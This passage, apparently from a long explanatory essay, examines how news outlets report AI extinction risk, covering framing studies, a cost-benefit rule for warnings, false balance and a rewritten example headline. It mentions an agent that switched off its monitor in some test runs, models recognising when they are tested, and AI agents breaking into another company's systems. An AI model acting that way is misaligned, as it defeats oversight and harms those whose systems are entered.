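The biggest omission is that none of these researchers gave one group of readers something like the alarmist Ostrel report and another group the measured version of the same facts. Hoes and Gilardi wrote all their headlines in the same newspaper style, so their experiments show the effect of reading about extinction rather than the effect of tone. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, but they did so to make machines sound human, not frightening. To show which element of a report mattered, an experiment would also need groups that read versions with one element changed at a time.

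Factual understanding is almost as neglected. Hou's team quizzed people on each article, but used the answers to exclude careless readers. A frightening article might make people remember more facts because it holds their attention, or fewer because they remember only the fear. Worry ratings alone would not show whether readers of one version recalled that the agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 runs while readers of another thought it did so every time.

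The researchers also measured reactions soon after reading. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of studies that questioned people more than once. The review found that the effects of news frames can outlast the first exposure. The Observatory's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Neither finding comes from research on stories about AI extinction, so the rise of 0.28 points could have lasted for months or disappeared within hours.

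Repeated exposure could make the effect larger or smaller. People who followed the news in September 2026 saw the same warning for weeks, often with a rebuttal from the president. Hou and colleagues suggest that small effects might add up over time, but people might equally get used to the warning and stop reacting to it. A single-session experiment cannot show which happens.

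## What would accurate reporting of an uncertain catastrophe look like?

An accurate report gives readers the right idea of how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and how much anybody knows about it. Calm wording does not guarantee this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests on AI models, found only weak evidence that current or near-future models could escape human control. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and says the result does not show that the risk is low. The headline "Little evidence that AI could escape control" would be calm but misleading, because most readers would take it as good news.

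Tests may also miss things because models can recognise when they are being tested, as Jacob Coxon pointed out in September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that this had become more common.

A frightening report can be careful. In September 2026 Axios ran the headline "Here's how AI could kill us all" above an article that gave a wide range of estimates, said there was no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's remark that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". One of the article's weaker passages reassured readers by citing the 2026 safety report for the claim that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. It didn't mention that the report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The break-in doesn't prove the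 claim wrong, but readers needed to know that the report predated it.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A newspaper can frighten people about a catastrophe that never comes, or play down one that does. Governments risk the same two errors. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

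A simple rule compares the two errors. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of the warning and the response to it. Staying silent costs *p* × *L* on average, so a warning is worth its cost when

$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose researchers warn that Ostrel's agents might set off a banking panic. Pausing the agents would cost $2 billion and would prevent a $500 billion loss if the panic were coming. If the chance of a panic is 1 percent, the pause prevents an average loss of $5 billion, which is more than it costs, so the warning is worth giving. The same is true at any probability above 0.4 percent.

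99 times out of 100, there would have been no panic anyway, and critics could call the warning a false alarm. An uneventful year is therefore poor evidence that a warning was irresponsible.

The rule is less useful when experts disagree widely on *p*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Experts also define "doom" differently, so these estimates don't all measure the same thing.

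Extinction also makes *L* so large that the rule justifies almost anything. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $1 million, a $2 billion warning is worth giving even if the chance of extinction is one in four million. LeCun's upper limit is 400 times higher. But *L* includes only losses that the response would prevent. If nobody knows what to do, the warning prevents no losses, however likely the disaster is. Information about remedies therefore matters as much as the probability.

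Repeated alarms may also tire people out. If each false alarm does damage *D* by making people ignore later warnings, the rule becomes

$$p \times L > C + (1 - p) \times D$$

In the banking example, the warning stops being worthwhile once *D* exceeds about $3 billion. No one has measured *D* well for news about AI.

How much trust a newspaper loses when a catastrophe it warned about doesn't happen probably depends on its wording. Events contradict a newspaper that said the catastrophe "will" happen, but not one that gave it a 1 percent chance. That is a good reason to prefer measured framing even when the danger is grave. A newspaper can also lose trust by staying silent, if readers later learn that its reporters knew of a serious warning and left it out.

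### False balance in both directions

For years, many reports on climate change paired a scientist with someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, which made a fringe view look like half of a debate. A programme about AI that pitted Yampolskiy against LeCun would make a similar mistake by presenting two extremes and leaving out everyone between them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' average estimate of the risk of extinction within 100 years was 14.4 percent.

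Giving opposing views equal space doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Kurtz (2025), in *Apocalypse Now?*, described a *New York Times* column that contrasted Yoshua Bengio's sleepless nights with the optimism of Meta's AI chief. Kurtz bet that readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep".

The opposite mistake is to treat a real split among experts as settled. According to Inside Privacy's account of the 2026 safety report, experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Bode nevertheless wrote that the press had falsely told people that software "had gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill" everyone. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had made no such claim about existing software. They feared future superintelligence, and refuting a claim about current software doesn't resolve that disagreement.

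Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), by contrast, overstated the warning. One of the pioneers was the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted more fully. He expected a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence without better alignment, and said that in that case "most people could die". Semafor's headline changed "most people" to extinction and left out the condition.

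Deciding who counts as an expert is hard too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Counting publications doesn't help much. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argues against existential risk from AI, but people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to write papers about it.

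### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate reporters have more than a century of temperature measurements and can compare old forecasts with what happened. Reporters covering the risk of extinction from AI have nothing comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts necessarily lack a track record even in predicting when AI will match people across most kinds of work.

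Researchers' answers are also unstable. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, and the median answer moved from 2060 to 2047. When the question was about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median differed by more than 69 years. A report that "scientists expect" one of these dates would leave out how much the answer depends on the wording of the question.

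"Most AI researchers think" is much weaker evidence than "most climate scientists have found", because AI researchers have no record of successful forecasts about superintelligence. This doesn't favour the sceptics, who have no such record either.

Some habits from climate reporting carry over to AI. At a March 2026 conference described in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), the climate journalist Akshat Rathi recalled that technology companies had promised to reach net zero by 2030 and later retreated from their climate commitments. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said that reporters publish many such announcements but seldom check whether they came true. Nobody can check a warning about 2030 yet, but reporters can ask its author what they expect to happen by 2027 and later check whether it did.

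### The case that AI is a normal technology

Reporters who want a serious opposing view can find one in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. They describe AI as a tool, predict that people can stay in control of it, and recommend policies based on that view.

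Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the delay between invention and use. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the big economic and social effects to take decades. Over that time, controlling AI would become a growing share of people's work. They reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities and consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

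They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to failures. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In terms of the rule above, they think such measures have a much higher *C* than supporters assume.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent could both be right, though a reporter might present them as opposites. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone can expect AI to be a normal technology and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The dispute is over whether a rapid loss of control is plausible enough to justify drastic precautions.

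The evidence since the essay appeared is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. After the July break-in, the word "tool" fits AI less well, though ordinary safety rules could have required the safeguards that OpenAI left out.

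A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the essay's argument wrong.

People from both sides worked on the 2026 safety report. Bengio chaired it, Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. A reporter could ask such people which facts they agree on before asking them to argue.

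### Did the alarmists of 2023 cause a backlash?

Dario Amodei believes that sensational warnings have already done lasting damage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024, often through social media. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without enough evidence. He argues that this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions instead of its risks.

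Amodei called the first part of this complaint "my impression" and cited no evidence for it. Studies of news coverage give it little support, since Ryazanov's team found no growth in the language of catastrophe after ChatGPT's release. But the team studied news sites, and Amodei was complaining mostly about social media. The best-known warning of 2023, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that Amodei signed, was not sensational.

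The polls fit a brief backlash better than a lasting one. In YouGov's surveys, Americans' concern about extinction was below its 2023 level in early 2025 but had almost returned to it by April 2026. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that the public "does seem to be very concerned with AI risks", so his claim must be mainly about politicians.

Politicians had other reasons to lose interest in AI's risks. Amodei pointed to the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. The United States also elected a president who wanted fewer restrictions on the industry. David Sacks, who advised that president on AI, counted Amodei among the "doomers" despite his sober tone.

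Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that a warning can also lose credibility when the proposed remedy is too mild. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, yet wanted governments to begin with laws requiring companies to disclose more. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass such a law. Hashim thought the gap between Amodei's warning and his proposals made it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf".

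By September 2026, politicians could discuss extinction openly, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the reactions of Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who agree on very little. If the warnings of 2023 had discredited the idea, the effect had worn off or the summer's security incidents had outweighed it. Lurid language probably put some people off, but there is no good evidence that it changed policy more than money and the election did.

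### What guidance do reporters have?

Journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards for covering AI by May 2026, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). The reporters it interviewed disagreed about whether to believe company founders. Jasmine Sun, who writes for *The Atlantic*, said that when Amodei predicts that "50% of white collar jobs are going to disappear by 2030, he believes that". The writer Ed Zitron replied that AI companies have an incentive to mislead. Sun may be right that Amodei is sincere, but she left "could" and "entry-level" out of his forecast, as many headlines did.

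The best-known advice is Kapoor and Narayanan's *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), which drew on more than 50 articles from five publications. The checklist is mainly about hype for AI products, but several of the pitfalls have close equivalents in stories about extinction.

| Pitfall | Example in the checklist | Equivalent in an extinction story |
|---|---|---|
| Treating company researchers as neutral | An article on exam software told almost entirely from the seller's side | An AI company's employee as the only expert |
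| Giving numbers without explaining them | A crime-prediction program with "90% accuracy" | A "10% chance" with no basis or time span |
| Burying the limitations | An expert's main caveat at the far end of an article | Dissent in the last paragraph |
| Labelling critics as "skeptics" | "Some skeptics argue", in place of their actual arguments | "Doomers" or "deniers", in place of theirs |

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's warnings, against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, has aged badly. It was sound advice in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, but AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. A reporter who avoided saying so would understate what happened in July. The advice still helps if it reminds the reporter to add who gave the agent its task and which safeguards were off.

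*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* says that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow current problems. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments found no consistent sign that such stories have this effect on readers.

Newer advice addresses extinction directly. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), written by a physicist, asks editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to state near the top whether the evidence is an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario. It also asks them to explain whether a probability is someone's judgement or a model's output. A date needs its own evidence, the paper argues, because dangerous abilities might arrive by 2030 but not be deployed, or not defeat every safeguard. The paper is just as critical of reassurance without evidence.

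Others want reporters to look harder at who is speaking. Rathi called AI stories that cite no experts "a real red flag". Garance Burke, who helped write the Associated Press's guidance on AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask who makes money from a system and which communities it may harm. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) urges journalists to learn about the movement behind many extinction warnings, a movement Torres belonged to for ten years.

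### One headline, rewritten

Suppose that Lena Marsh, an invented researcher at Ostrel, gives an interview about the future of AI. A newspaper reports it like this:

> **AI will wipe out humanity by 2036, insider warns**
>
> The human race has ten years left, according to a top scientist who has seen the machines up close.

Marsh had actually given a probability, and had talked about most people dying rather than everyone. A reporter who checked her words and called two other researchers could write this instead:

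> **Ostrel researcher sees 8% chance that AI kills most people by 2036; two outside experts disagree**
>
> Lena Marsh, who tests AI agents for Ostrel, thinks there is an 8 percent chance that AI will kill most of humanity by the end of 2036. She calls the figure a personal judgement and did not calculate it. She cites the speed of progress and a test in which an agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 runs. Two outside researchers read her argument. One puts the chance below 1 percent because he expects companies to catch such faults early, and the other puts it at 20 percent. All three want independent inspectors to test new agents before release, which Parliament will vote on in March.

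The new version is still frightening, and should be if Marsh is right. It replaces a certainty with her estimate and explains it. This matters because, as Axios observed, people inside AI companies may use "10 percent" to express deep uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety alarm.

Coxon appealed mainly to his fellow researchers in September, as Fortune noted. With extra work, a reporter can find something more useful to other readers by asking what the source wants and whether anyone is about to decide on it.

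The headline is long, so an editor might have to cut it after "2036". That would remove the disagreement but keep the source, the probability and the date. Cutting "8% chance" instead would bring back the original error.

A later paragraph could list the observations that would change the forecast, which Davila Montenegro thinks every credible forecast should include. Marsh might say that she would halve her estimate if agents went two years without tampering with their monitors, even when they believed nobody was watching. The newspaper could then check her reasoning in 2028, without waiting until 2036.
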